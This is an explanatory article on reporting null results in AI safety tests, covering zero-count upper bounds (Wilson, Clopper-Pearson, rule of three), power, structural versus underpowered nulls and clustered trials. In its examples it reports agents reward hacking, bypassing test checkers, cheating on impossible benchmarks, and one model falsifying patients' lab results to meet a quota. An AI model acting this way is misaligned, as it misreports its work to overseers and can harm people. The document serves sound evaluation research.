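# Reporting null results in AI safety measurement: zero counts, Wilson bounds, and structural versus underpowered nulls

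## What a count of zero can mean

A null result means that a study did not find the behaviour or difference it looked for. In AI safety measurement, this is usually a count of zero, where researchers run a model many times in a test and find no cases of some unwanted behaviour. Developers and regulators rely on such counts when they decide whether a system is fit for release. Yet Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot. They reanalysed published data and judged several widely cited negative findings too weak to support the policy claims based on them.

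In an invented study, a team wants to know whether a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, will cheat on a test. A small program called a checker decides whether the agent's work passes. The team deliberately leaves a flaw in the checker by storing the expected answers in a file that the agent can open. The team runs the agent 200 times, and a second model, acting as judge, reads the record of every run and flags none. The team must now decide how to report a count of 0 in 200.

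### What the team is counting

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, such as a student getting a good mark on homework by copying another student instead of learning the material. Many researchers call this reward hacking. A gaming event is a trial in which the model scores by exploiting the test instead of doing the intended task, even if it breaks no stated rule. According to NIST, the US standards institute, whose AI centre CAISI tests models, the measurement depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

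A trial is one complete attempt at the test, and the rate is the share of trials that would contain a gaming event if the team could run trials forever. Both definitions involve choices. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests agents on text games, could have counted a trial as a single game or as a chain of games in which the agent keeps its memory. It measures the rate over chains because hacking often starts only after the agent has built up some context.

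Whether a study has a zero to report can depend on which event it counts. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, 13.8% of 1,300 runs contained at least one action that looked like an exploit, and 10.2% submitted work with a clear bypass of the checker. No run earned a reward that way, since the defences caught all 132 bypasses. The 13.8% figure is more useful for judging the agents' inclinations, and the zero for judging the integrity of the scores. *OWE-Bench* (2026) has a stricter rule for attempts, counting one only if the agent carries out the action and the commands themselves show its purpose. Attempts that the agent later reverted or that a safeguard blocked still count. The benchmark's audit excludes eleven borderline cases but lists them, so readers can draw the line elsewhere.

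### Four explanations

Zero flags in 200 runs fits four explanations, and more than one of them can hold at once.

- The behaviour is truly rare or absent. The agent could have read the answer file to its advantage, and it almost never does so, or never.
- There were too few trials. The agent games the checker now and then, and 200 runs happened to miss it.
- The setup offered no occasion. Perhaps every task was so easy that the agent passed honestly each time, or the agent had no way of discovering that the file existed.
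- The detector missed it. The agent did copy answers, and the judge took the result for honest work.

Only the first of these is the good news that people tend to infer from a zero. The last is a common problem, and NIST labels its measured cheating figures as lower bounds. The models that review transcripts for NIST rate their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and the reported results include only cases averaging 5 or more. A stricter threshold on the same transcripts would either leave the count unchanged or reduce it, possibly to zero.

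### The probability of seeing nothing

Chance is the easiest of the four to put a number on. Let p be the true rate. A single trial then passes without an event with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, these probabilities multiply, and the probability that n trials all pass without an event is

(1 − p)^n

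If an agent games 1% of its runs, the probability of observing no gaming in 200 trials is 0.99^200, or about 13%. That probability falls to about 2% if the true rate is 2%, and rises to 82% if the true rate is 0.1%. The team's count of zero is therefore good evidence against a rate of 2%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

Real counts fall in the uncertain part of this range. In *SWE-Marathon*, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a clear bypass in one of its 200 runs, or 0.5%. If that were its true rate, another 200 runs would contain no clear bypass 37% of the time, and someone might then report that the model does not do this. A zero can remain uncertain even after many more attempts. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which models train on their own output, includes problems that the original model failed in all 1,408 recorded attempts. A model that solved such a problem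 once in 2,000 attempts on average would still fail all 1,408 about half the time, but a calculation that treats the observed rate as the true rate would give it no chance of a later success.

The formula can also provide evidence that a rate has changed. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 14 of 88 tasks under the base prompt, and 0 of 89 and 0 of 88 under two stricter prompts. If each run still had an independent 16% chance of a hack, the probability of seeing no hacks in 89 runs would be about 2 in 10 million. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the zeros, although the rate under the stricter prompts may still be a percent or so.

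Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. When a single flagged event counts as detection and the judge misses nothing, power equals 1 − (1 − p)^n. The invented study has 87% power against a rate of 1% but 18% against a rate of 0.1%, so calling it "well powered" is meaningless without naming the rate. *Phantom Gains* states the rule: "A null detection is uninformative without the power that produced it." The paper's study would have needed about 249 relevant events for each method to tell two of its self-training methods apart with 80% power, but its pilot yielded 24.

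A confidence interval is a range of rates compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals computed from it would contain the true rate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports an exploit rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with an interval from 10.0% to 18.5%. When the count is zero, the lower end of the interval is 0, so only the upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the data, is informative. The benchmark reports an upper bound of at most 1.3% for the two models with the lowest exploit rates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The Wilson method, a standard way to compute these intervals, gives an upper bound of about 1.9% for 0 in 200.

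Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no statistically significant difference between treatments. Usually, they wrote, such a trial has shown only an absence of evidence of a difference. One of their examples compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation reported with the trial had called for 1,800. If the difference the investigators thought worthwhile was real, the trial had a 5% chance of reaching significance. Its confidence interval allowed for differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, but the investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

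The error can do harm. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five reached significance. The pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors had gone without that knowledge for years because most of the individual trials looked like failures.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from tool failures, lists the smallest effect that each of its null comparisons had 80% power to detect. These effects range from 17 to 23 percentage points, so the study warns against reading its nulls as proof that the conditions are equivalent. Listing them lets readers judge how informative each null result is.

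### Underpowered and structural nulls

More runs help when a study had too few, but not when its tasks gave the agent no occasion for the behavior being measured. Suppose the agent could easily solve every task in the invented study honestly. Another 1,800 clean runs would push the computed upper bound below 0.2%, but the team would still know nothing about what the agent does with a task it cannot solve.

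Distinguishing an underpowered null from a structural null requires three terms. An eligible trial is one in which gaming was available to the model, within its ability, and offered some advantage over honest work. The sweet spot is the range of tasks or settings that produces eligible trials. The effect floor is the smallest rate of gaming that would matter, fixed before anyone sees the data. A zero count is an underpowered null if there were too few eligible trials to bring its upper bound below the effect floor. It is a structural null if the setup has no sweet spot for the model tested. Running more of the same trials would help only with an underpowered null. If there were enough eligible trials to bring the upper bound below the floor, the null is informative. *Making Null Results Credible* (Favero, Belardinelli et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction between precise nulls and nulls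 from samples too small to support much of a conclusion.

"Structural null" is not a settled term, so readers who meet it elsewhere should check what the writer means. The nearest established idea comes from the statistics of contingency tables, which count people or things by two or more characteristics. Some cells in these tables are empty. *Fixed and Random Zeroes*, a set of Carnegie Mellon course notes, gives the example of sorting professional baseball players by whether they have hit a home run. The row for those who have will probably be empty on the first day of the season, but a whole season should fill it. This is a sampling zero, which means the event has a positive probability but has not happened yet. A structural zero stays empty however long one counts. The textbook passage *The Problem of Zeros* gives the classic case of male hysterectomies and traces such zeros to "the nature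 of the phenomenon or the design of the study". The idea is useful for AI tests because it includes zeros that result from a study's design.

Zero-inflated models carry the distinction over to data in which both kinds of zero are mixed together. As Feng (2021), in *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data*, explains, these models assume that some subjects are not at risk at all and always score zero, while others are at risk and may score zero by chance. Applied to trials with a yes-or-no outcome, let π be the share of trials with no occasion for gaming and r the rate of gaming where there is one. The probability that a trial shows nothing is then

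π + (1 − π)(1 − r) = 1 − (1 − π)r

Suppose an agent has an occasion to game in only one run in ten, and games in 10% of those runs. Its overall rate is 1%, so there is a 13% chance of seeing no gaming in 200 runs. The chance is the same for an agent that has an occasion in every run and games in 1% of them, but the first agent is ten times as likely to game when it can. *Analysis of zero inflated dichotomous variables from a Bayesian perspective* describes the same dilution in occupational health. People who were never ill during a study cannot have gone to work ill, so including them makes the habit look rarer than it is among people who were ill.

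The borrowing has limits. A zero-inflated model normally has some positive counts, which help to estimate how many of the zeros are structural. When every count is zero, "no occasion ever arose" and "the agent never took one" fit the data equally well. Evidence to separate them has to come from outside the count, for instance from a positive control, a trial or model in which the behaviour is known to occur. The statistical theory is also less tidy than the textbook pair suggests. *Testing the fit of relational models* (2016) calls it "somewhat informal" and argues for a longer list of reasons for an empty cell: logic may rule the combination out, the particular population may lack it, the sample may have missed it, or the data collection may never have observed it. That list comes close to the four explanations of the team's zero.

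A structural null can change when the task changes, unlike a count of male hysterectomies, which is zero by definition. It was logically possible for the agent to game the task, and a harder task might have been enough to make it do so. It therefore matters whether "structural" means that an event is impossible or only that the task gave the agent no reason to do it.

A count of zero can mean that the test happened to contain no occasion for the behavior. Sigma Nutrition's *Null By Design* describes a similar problem in trials that give a nutrient to people who already get enough of it. The failure to find a benefit reflects the choice of participants, so the value of the nutrient remains an open question. If the invented team used only easy tasks, its zero likewise reflects the choice of tasks, and the team should change them before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

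In a structural null, the team has searched the whole range of conditions and found no occasion for gaming. They might vary the tasks from trivial to impossible and the answer file from hidden to plainly visible, and establish at each setting whether the agent could game the task and would gain by doing so. If no setting meets both conditions, that is a finding about this model in this setup. Kolluru and Sportsman (2026), in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, report a comparable case from outside safety. They added a graph of related skills to a search tool, found that it did not improve the results, and then measured why. Of the links they had added, 98.6% joined skills that the search method's own similarity measure had already paired, so the graph added almost nothing new. They call this a "structural reason", and they had to demonstrate it separately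 from the null.

A search of this kind has to include settings where cheating is more likely, such as tasks with no honest way to pass. NIST recounts that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. Even the result of a complete search applies only to the model tested. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight flaw in a specification where a poorer one finds none. The next version of the coding agent may therefore cheat in some setting of the same 200-run environment, even if this version cheated in none.

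## Calculating the upper bound with the Wilson interval

The team with no flags in 200 runs needs an upper bound, and the formula in most introductory statistics textbooks gives it a bound of zero. That formula, the Wald interval, starts from the observed rate p̂, the number of events x divided by the number of trials n, and puts an equal margin on either side:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The part after z is the standard error, an estimate of how much the observed rate would vary if the team repeated the study. The multiplier z depends on the confidence level. It is 1.96 for a 95% interval, because a normal curve has 2.5% of its area beyond 1.96 standard errors on each side.

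With no events, p̂ is 0, so the standard error is also 0 and the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this means the agent never games the checker, whether there were 200 clean runs or only three. One event in 200 runs would give an interval from −0.48% to 1.48%, so changing a single run moves the upper bound from 1.48% to 0. The lower bound of −0.48% is also impossible, because a rate cannot be negative.

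The bootstrap, a popular way to get intervals by resampling the observed data, fails in the same way, since every sample drawn from 200 zeros contains only zeros. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models that control simulated robots break safety rules while completing their tasks. It uses the bootstrap for its score for the severity of violations, but Wilson intervals for proportions, one of which is zero.

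### How often the textbook interval is wrong

The coverage of an interval method is the probability that the interval contains the true rate, for a given true rate and number of trials. A 95% method should have coverage of about 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated the coverage of the Wald interval and several alternatives in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001). They note that for any fixed number of trials, Wald coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0.

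If the agent's true rate in the invented study is 0.1%, 82% of such studies will contain no events. Each of these gives an interval from 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate, so the "95%" interval has coverage of about 18%.

Adding trials does not reliably improve coverage. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the upper end of the interval after exactly one event is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592. At 592 trials, the interval therefore misses the true rate in every study with exactly one event, which is about 15% of studies. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and falls to 85.2% at 954.

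A common rule in the 11 textbooks that Brown and colleagues sampled allows the Wald interval only if the expected numbers of events and non-events are both at least 5, or in some books 10. A researcher cannot check this without knowing the true rate. Even when the condition holds, coverage can fall to 87.5% with the threshold of 5 and 92.6% with 10, however many trials there are. Some books apply the rule to the observed counts instead, which excludes the Wald interval when the count is zero but does not provide an alternative.

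### Deriving the Wilson interval

*Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927) appears to have introduced the alternative now called the Wilson interval. It comes from inverting a test of whether the observed rate would be surprisingly far from a candidate rate p if p were true. The 95% interval contains every p that the test does not reject at the 5% level.

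The test that Wilson's interval inverts is the score test, which measures the distance in standard errors:

(p̂ − p)/√(p(1 − p)/n)

The Wald interval comes from a similar test that calculates the standard error from the observed rate p̂. The score test uses the candidate rate p instead, so its standard error does not fall to zero when the count is zero.

Suppose there were no events in 100 trials. For a candidate rate of 3%, the standard error is 1.71 percentage points, so the observed 0% lies 1.76 standard errors below the candidate. That is less than 1.96, so 3% is inside the interval. For a candidate rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.18 percentage points and the observed 0% lies 2.29 standard errors below, so 5% is outside the interval. The upper bound is therefore between 3% and 5%.

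To find it exactly, set the distance to at most z in either direction and square both sides:

n(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)

Collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic inequality:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0

The inequality holds between the two roots, and these are the ends of the Wilson interval:

[np̂ + z²/2 ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one clear bypass in 200 runs of *SWE-Marathon*, a rate of 0.5%. The formula gives an interval from 0.09% to 2.78%. Neither end is negative, and the observed rate is much nearer the lower end, which is reasonable because a rate near zero can't be much lower.

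When there are no events, p̂ is 0 and the last term of the quadratic disappears:

(n + z²)p² − z²p ≤ 0

One root is p = 0. Dividing by p gives the other, so the interval is

[0, z²/(n + z²)]

For 95% confidence, z² is 3.84 and the upper bound is 3.84/(n + 3.84). The hypothetical team, with 200 runs, gets 3.84/203.84, or 1.88%. At these low rates the bound is close to 3.84/n, a rate that would produce 3.84 events on average in n runs. The Wilson interval therefore excludes rates at which the team should have expected more than about four events.

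The same calculation applies to the zero in *SafeVLA-Bench*. One robot model, OpenVLA-7B, made 200 attempts at a set of object-handling tasks. Of these, 139 succeeded and 29 were unsafe, but none was both. The Wilson upper bound on the share of all attempts that end in an unsafe success is again 1.88%. For the share of successes that are unsafe, the denominator is the 139 successful attempts, and the bound rises to 2.69%.

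### Other formulas for the same zero

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, skips the normal curve and works directly with the probability of the observed count. Statisticians call it exact for that reason. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a probability of just 2.5%. For a count of zero, that probability is (1 − p)^n, so the limit has a short formula:

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

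This is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The rule of three is a shortcut for the one-sided bound. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to medical readers in 1983 with *If nothing goes wrong, is everything alright?* It lets anyone estimate the bound for a reported zero without a calculator, and it is conservative because 3/n is always slightly above the exact bound.

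Agresti and Coull proposed their interval in 1998 as an easier version of Wilson's. The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the rate you get by adding z²/2 events and z²/2 non-events to the data, about two of each at 95% confidence. The Agresti–Coull interval adds these imaginary trials and then applies the Wald formula to the enlarged sample. After a zero count, the lower end is negative, so people replace it with 0.

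The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior distribution for the rate, updates it with the data, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. After no events in n trials, the upper limit is the 97.5% point of a Beta(1/2, n + 1/2) distribution. Calculating it requires software or a table. By convention, the lower limit is 0.

The table gives each method's upper bound for a count of zero. To compare the methods, the last column gives the probability of seeing no events in 100 independent trials if the true rate equaled that method's bound for n = 100.

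| Method | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 300 | n = 1,000 | Chance of no events at the n = 100 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 11.35% | 3.70% | 1.26% | 0.383% | 2.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided 95% | 11.57% | 3.62% | 1.22% | 0.368% | 2.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided 95% | 9.50% | 2.95% | 0.99% | 0.299% | 5.0% |
| Rule of three | 10.00% | 3.00% | 1.00% | 0.300% | 4.8% |
| Agresti–Coull, two-sided 95% | 13.47% | 4.44% | 1.52% | 0.462% | 1.1% |
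| Jeffreys, two-sided 95% | 7.97% | 2.47% | 0.83% | 0.251% | 8.2% |

All six bounds are roughly a constant divided by n, so ten times as many trials give a bound about a tenth as high. The methods differ mostly in that constant, which for large n is 3.84 for Wilson, 3.69 for two-sided Clopper–Pearson, 3.00 for one-sided Clopper–Pearson, 4.64 for Agresti–Coull and 2.51 for Jeffreys.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

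Two teams that each observe no gaming in 300 trials can both use the Clopper–Pearson method correctly and report different upper bounds at 95% confidence. A one-sided 95% bound is below 1%, while the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1.22%. The second figure is higher because, as an upper bound alone, it has 97.5% confidence. A reader who sees only "95%" may conclude that the team reporting the lower figure has the safer agent.

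Switching to the one-sided bound only when the count is zero can raise the procedure's total error above 5%. The two-sided interval reserves 2.5% for errors at its lower end. That reserve looks unnecessary after a zero count, because the lower end is 0 and cannot be too high, but the procedure also covers studies that find events, where the lower end can be wrong. Suppose a team reports a two-sided interval whenever it finds events and a one-sided bound whenever it finds none. With 100 trials and a true rate just above 2.95%, it would miss the true rate in the 5% of studies with no events and in the 1.0% with eight or more, where the two-sided interval starts too high. The total error is then 6.0%, and the two allowances together would permit up to 7.5%.

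A team that cares only about the upper end, whatever the count, can use a one-sided bound if it makes that choice before seeing the data.

### The one-sided Wilson bound is too low

When there are zero events, Wilson's formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound that is too low. The one-sided version replaces 1.96 with 1.645, the point that leaves 5% of a normal curve on one side. With 100 trials, the bound is 2.71/102.71, or 2.63%, while the exact one-sided bound is 2.95%. A true rate of 2.63% would produce no events in 100 trials 6.9% of the time, so the Wilson bound provides only about 93% confidence.

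Larger samples do not correct the error in the one-sided 95% Wilson bound. As n grows, the chance of seeing no events when the true rate equals the bound approaches about 6.7%, rather than the intended 5%. The error arises because the normal curve is symmetric, while the distribution of a rare count is skewed and stops at zero. For low rates, the Wilson upper limit on the expected number of events is z², which is 2.71 when z is 1.645, while the correct one-sided limit is 3.00. At the two-sided 95% level, the Wilson limit is 3.84 and the exact limit is 3.69, so the error is small and conservative.

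The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson upper bounds nearly agree only at the 95% level. For a two-sided 99% interval after no events in 100 trials, the Wilson bound is 6.22% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 5.16%. At levels other than two-sided 95%, the exact Clopper–Pearson formula is the better choice for a zero count.

Brown and colleagues caution more generally that the Wilson interval's errors at its two ends tend to cancel, so its total coverage can be close to 95% even when each end is inaccurate on its own. They add that one-sided accuracy may be an appropriate secondary requirement where people will interpret the limits one-sidedly. A zero count is such a case because readers use only the upper bound.

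### Wilson is not always tighter than Clopper–Pearson

At zero events, the Wilson upper bound is lower than the two-sided Clopper–Pearson bound only up to 45 trials. From 46 trials on it is higher, as the table shows for 100, 300 and 1,000. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative", so a researcher may choose Wilson expecting a narrower interval and get a wider one. For the 200 attempts in *SafeVLA-Bench*, Wilson gives an upper bound of 1.88% and Clopper–Pearson 1.83%.

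A gap of that size is harmless, and Wilson remains a reasonable choice for a table of proportions. But its narrowness does not justify using it for a zero count. Even with one event in 100 trials, the two upper limits are both 5.45%. The Wilson interval is narrower because its lower limit is higher, at 0.18% instead of 0.03%.

### Coverage near zero

That higher starting point causes the Wilson interval's best-known weakness. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage stays acceptably close to 95% over most of the range of true rates but has deep dips near 0 and 1. In large samples, the coverage of a 95% interval drops to 83.8% when the true rate is about 0.1765/n.

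After one event, the Wilson interval starts at 0.1765/n, or 0.177% with 100 trials. If the true rate is just below that, about 16% of studies will contain at least one event, and all of their intervals will start above the true rate and miss it. The other 84% will contain no events, and their interval, from 0 to 3.70%, will include the true rate, so this dip in coverage comes entirely from studies that observed at least one event.

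Brown and colleagues propose correcting the Wilson interval by replacing its lower limit after one, two or sometimes three events with a limit from the Poisson distribution, which describes rare counts better than a normal curve does. After one event in 100 trials, this reduces the lower limit from 0.177% to 0.051%. The correction does not change the upper limit after zero events.

For a zero count, the relevant error is instead a true rate above the upper bound. With 100 trials, any rate above the Wilson bound of 3.70% would produce no events less than 2.3% of the time. A team that reports this bound whenever it finds no events will therefore report too low a bound in at most 2.3% of all its studies of this size, whatever the true rate. This maximum rises to 2.7% for 30 trials, 3.9% for 10, and more than 5% for fewer than seven.

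The Jeffreys interval's coverage also dips near zero, but here the cause is the upper limit after zero events, which Brown and colleagues describe as too small. With 100 trials, that limit is 2.47%. If the true rate were slightly higher, there would still be no events about 8% of the time, and the bound would be false. They replace it with the Clopper–Pearson limit, which raises the bound to 3.62%. For 30 trials, their tables show the bound rising from 8.0% to 11.6%. Readers of a Jeffreys bound on a zero count should check whether it includes this correction, since the uncorrected bound is about a third lower.

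The Wilson interval does well away from the boundary. When the true rate implies at least one expected event, its minimum coverage in large samples is 92%, compared with 86% for Wald. With at least five expected events, the minimums are 93.6% and 87%.

### Which interval to choose

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval should have at least 95% coverage or about 95%. The comments published with the paper by Brown and colleagues include both views. George Casella, who favours a guarantee, wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta also preferred coverage above the stated level to coverage below it. They argued that ease of calculation no longer matters in practice because computers do the work.

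Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee derived from one is also approximate. Contemporary methods generally aim for coverage close to the stated level, and guaranteeing a minimum coverage makes intervals longer. In Corcoran and Mehta's comparison, which used 25 trials, the guaranteed intervals could be about 10% longer than Wilson's. Those intervals were refinements of Clopper–Pearson that keep its guarantee but are less conservative. In another comment, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull said they would use the Wilson interval in practice and keep their own for elementary teaching.

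For an AI test, the exact formula is exact only if the trials are independent, the rate is the same in each, and the judge misses nothing. When those assumptions fail, the exact and Wilson intervals can both be wrong by much more than they differ from each other.

For a count of zero, however, the usual objection that exact methods give wider intervals mostly does not apply. From 46 trials on, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson bound guarantees coverage and is lower than Wilson's. In Corcoran and Mehta's own comparison, their guaranteed intervals were also shorter on average than Wilson's when the true rate was below 10%. The Clopper–Pearson formula for a zero count is as easy to calculate as Wilson's.

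When a report gives a single zero count and claims only an upper bound, the exact bound is the better choice. It should be one-sided if the team decided on that in advance, and two-sided otherwise. For a table that mixes zeros with other counts, the two-sided Wilson interval is more convenient because one formula works for every row and has good average coverage. It is slightly cautious for zeros from at least 46 trials. With fewer trials, the exact two-sided bound is safer for the zeros.

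The other candidates are less suitable here. Brown and colleagues suggest Agresti–Coull for samples of 40 or more, mainly because it is easy to remember, but its upper bound after a zero count in 100 trials is 20% higher than Wilson's. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, also found that its intervals were the longest on average of the five methods they compared. Casella suggests adding a continuity correction to the Wilson interval to adjust for counts being whole numbers, but this is even more cautious. It gives an upper bound of 4.61% after no events in 100 trials, although a true rate that high would produce no events less than 1% of the time.

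For the invented team, the Wilson bound is 1.88%, the exact two-sided bound is 1.83% and the exact one-sided bound is 1.49%. Switching from Wilson to the exact two-sided method changes the bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while switching from two sides to one changes it by about a third of a point. If the effect floor were 1.5%, the team could call its null informative only with the one-sided bound.

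## Counting independent trials and missed events

Tests of AI agents often violate two of the assumptions behind these bounds, that n counts independent trials and that the judge misses nothing.

### Repeated runs of one task

Suppose the team runs a larger study, with 40 tasks run ten times each, and the judge again flags nothing. If all 400 runs are independent, the Wilson bound is 0.95%. But runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. The answer file may be easy to find in one task and hard to find in another, and that doesn't change between runs.

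Two agents can both have an overall gaming rate of 1% and differ greatly in how likely they are to be caught in this study. The first games any run of any task with a probability of 1%, so the chance of seeing no gaming in 400 runs is 0.99^400, or 1.8%. The second always games one kind of task, which makes up 1% of all tasks, and never games the rest. It goes undetected if none of the 40 tasks is of that kind, which has a probability of 0.99^40, or 67%. Running each task ten times instead of once doesn't lower that probability.

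The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for repeated agent runs as the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. If a single run has variance σ², the total over m runs of a task has variance mσ² plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, which adds up to

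mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of trials, which replaces n in the formula for the bound. With ten runs of each of 40 tasks, the results are:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Wilson upper bound |
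|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 0.95% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 211 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 108 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 73 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 40 | 8.8% |

The last row is the bound for a team that counts only tasks. At ρ = 0.5, increasing the number of runs per task from 10 to 100 lowers the bound only from 5.0% to 4.6%, because the effective number of trials cannot exceed 40/0.5, or 80. The team would get a much lower bound by using its original 400 runs on 400 different tasks.

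Substantial correlations occur in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without allowing for groups of related questions. On MGSM, a test with 250 maths problems in ten languages each, allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 for groups of ten. These scores were for correct answers, so the correlation for gaming could be quite different.

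The design effect is also only approximate for a zero count, because it describes variance, while the probability of observing no events depends on the full distribution of rates across tasks. If ρ is 0.5 and the tasks' rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying rates, the exact upper bound for this study is 3.1%. If instead a few tasks share a gaming rate of about one half and the rest have a rate of zero, the bound is 4.6%. The 5.0% in the table is slightly conservative even in the second case.

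### These tasks, or tasks like them

Whether the correlation matters depends on the claim. If the team wants to know only the agent's average rate on these 40 tasks, all 400 runs count, provided that repeated runs of each task are independent. The bound of 0.95% then holds even if gaming is much more likely on some tasks than others, but it applies only to the average. For any single task, ten clean runs give an exact upper bound of 31%.

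Most readers want to know about tasks like these, including ones the team did not write. Miller's method treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger, unseen population. On this view, the team has sampled 40 tasks, and repeated runs only improve its knowledge of each one. *GYROval* cites a related result by Abadie and colleagues: the need to adjust for clusters depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned treatments, not just on whether outcomes within a cluster are correlated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* says that common ways of reporting benchmark results can confuse different notions of performance. A report of a zero count should therefore state which of the two rates its bound describes.

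### Zeros give no estimate of the correlation

A team can estimate ρ from its own data if the data include both events and non-events. If all 400 trials are zeros, the variances between and within tasks are both zero, so the ratio that defines ρ is 0/0. The data could come from either of the two agents above.

The usual adjustments for clustering fail on a zero count, as do the Wald interval and the ordinary bootstrap. Miller's clustered standard error is zero, and a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks, gives an interval of zero width. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, makes clustered intervals easier to compute, but no software can estimate the correlation within tasks when every outcome is zero.

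Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the Wald interval and the standard errors that Miller recommends. For independent questions, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both had coverage close to the stated level, while 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. When the questions came in groups, neither the Wilson interval nor clustered standard errors worked well. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate had the right coverage across sample sizes.

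That model can produce a bound from zeros because its prior distribution supplies the missing information. The prior used by Bowyer and colleagues has a median ρ of about 0.6. With that prior, the model gives an upper limit between 5% and 6% for the team's 40 tasks and 400 clean runs. A different prior would give a different limit, so a team using this approach should report its prior with the result. NIST also favours explicit models, and analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models. These mixed models separate the effect of each question from the remaining variation. When every result is zero, they too depend on the analyst's assumptions about the variation between tasks.

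A team can instead estimate ρ from a pilot study or from another model that gamed the same tasks. Without such evidence, it can report the bounds for ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, which are 0.95% and 8.8% here, and use the higher one for any claim about new tasks.

### Two published zeros

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 simulated workplace scenarios where breaking a rule would help them meet a performance target. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Minimax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify. Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the outcome and one that only presents it as desirable, which makes 80 runs per model. In a revised version of the paper that covers newer models, Claude Opus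 4.7 had no violations in its 80 runs, which are clustered by scenario.

Li and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling scenarios, keeping both versions of each scenario together. GPT-5.5 had violations in 21.2% of its runs, with an interval from 10.0% to 33.8%. The interval for Claude Opus 4.7 was 0 to 0, so they added a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 8.81%, based on violations in 0 of 40 scenarios. They labelled this bound "a different estimand", meaning a different quantity to be estimated.

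The table's main figure is the share of runs with a violation, but 8.81% is an upper bound on the share of scenarios with a violation in at least one of their two runs. GPT-5.5, for example, had violations in 17 of 80 runs (21.2%) and in 11 of 40 scenarios (27.5%). The share of runs cannot exceed the share of scenarios, so the 8.81% bound is also valid for runs, though cautious. Treating the 80 runs as independent would give an exact bound of 4.5%, which is too low if violations cluster by scenario.

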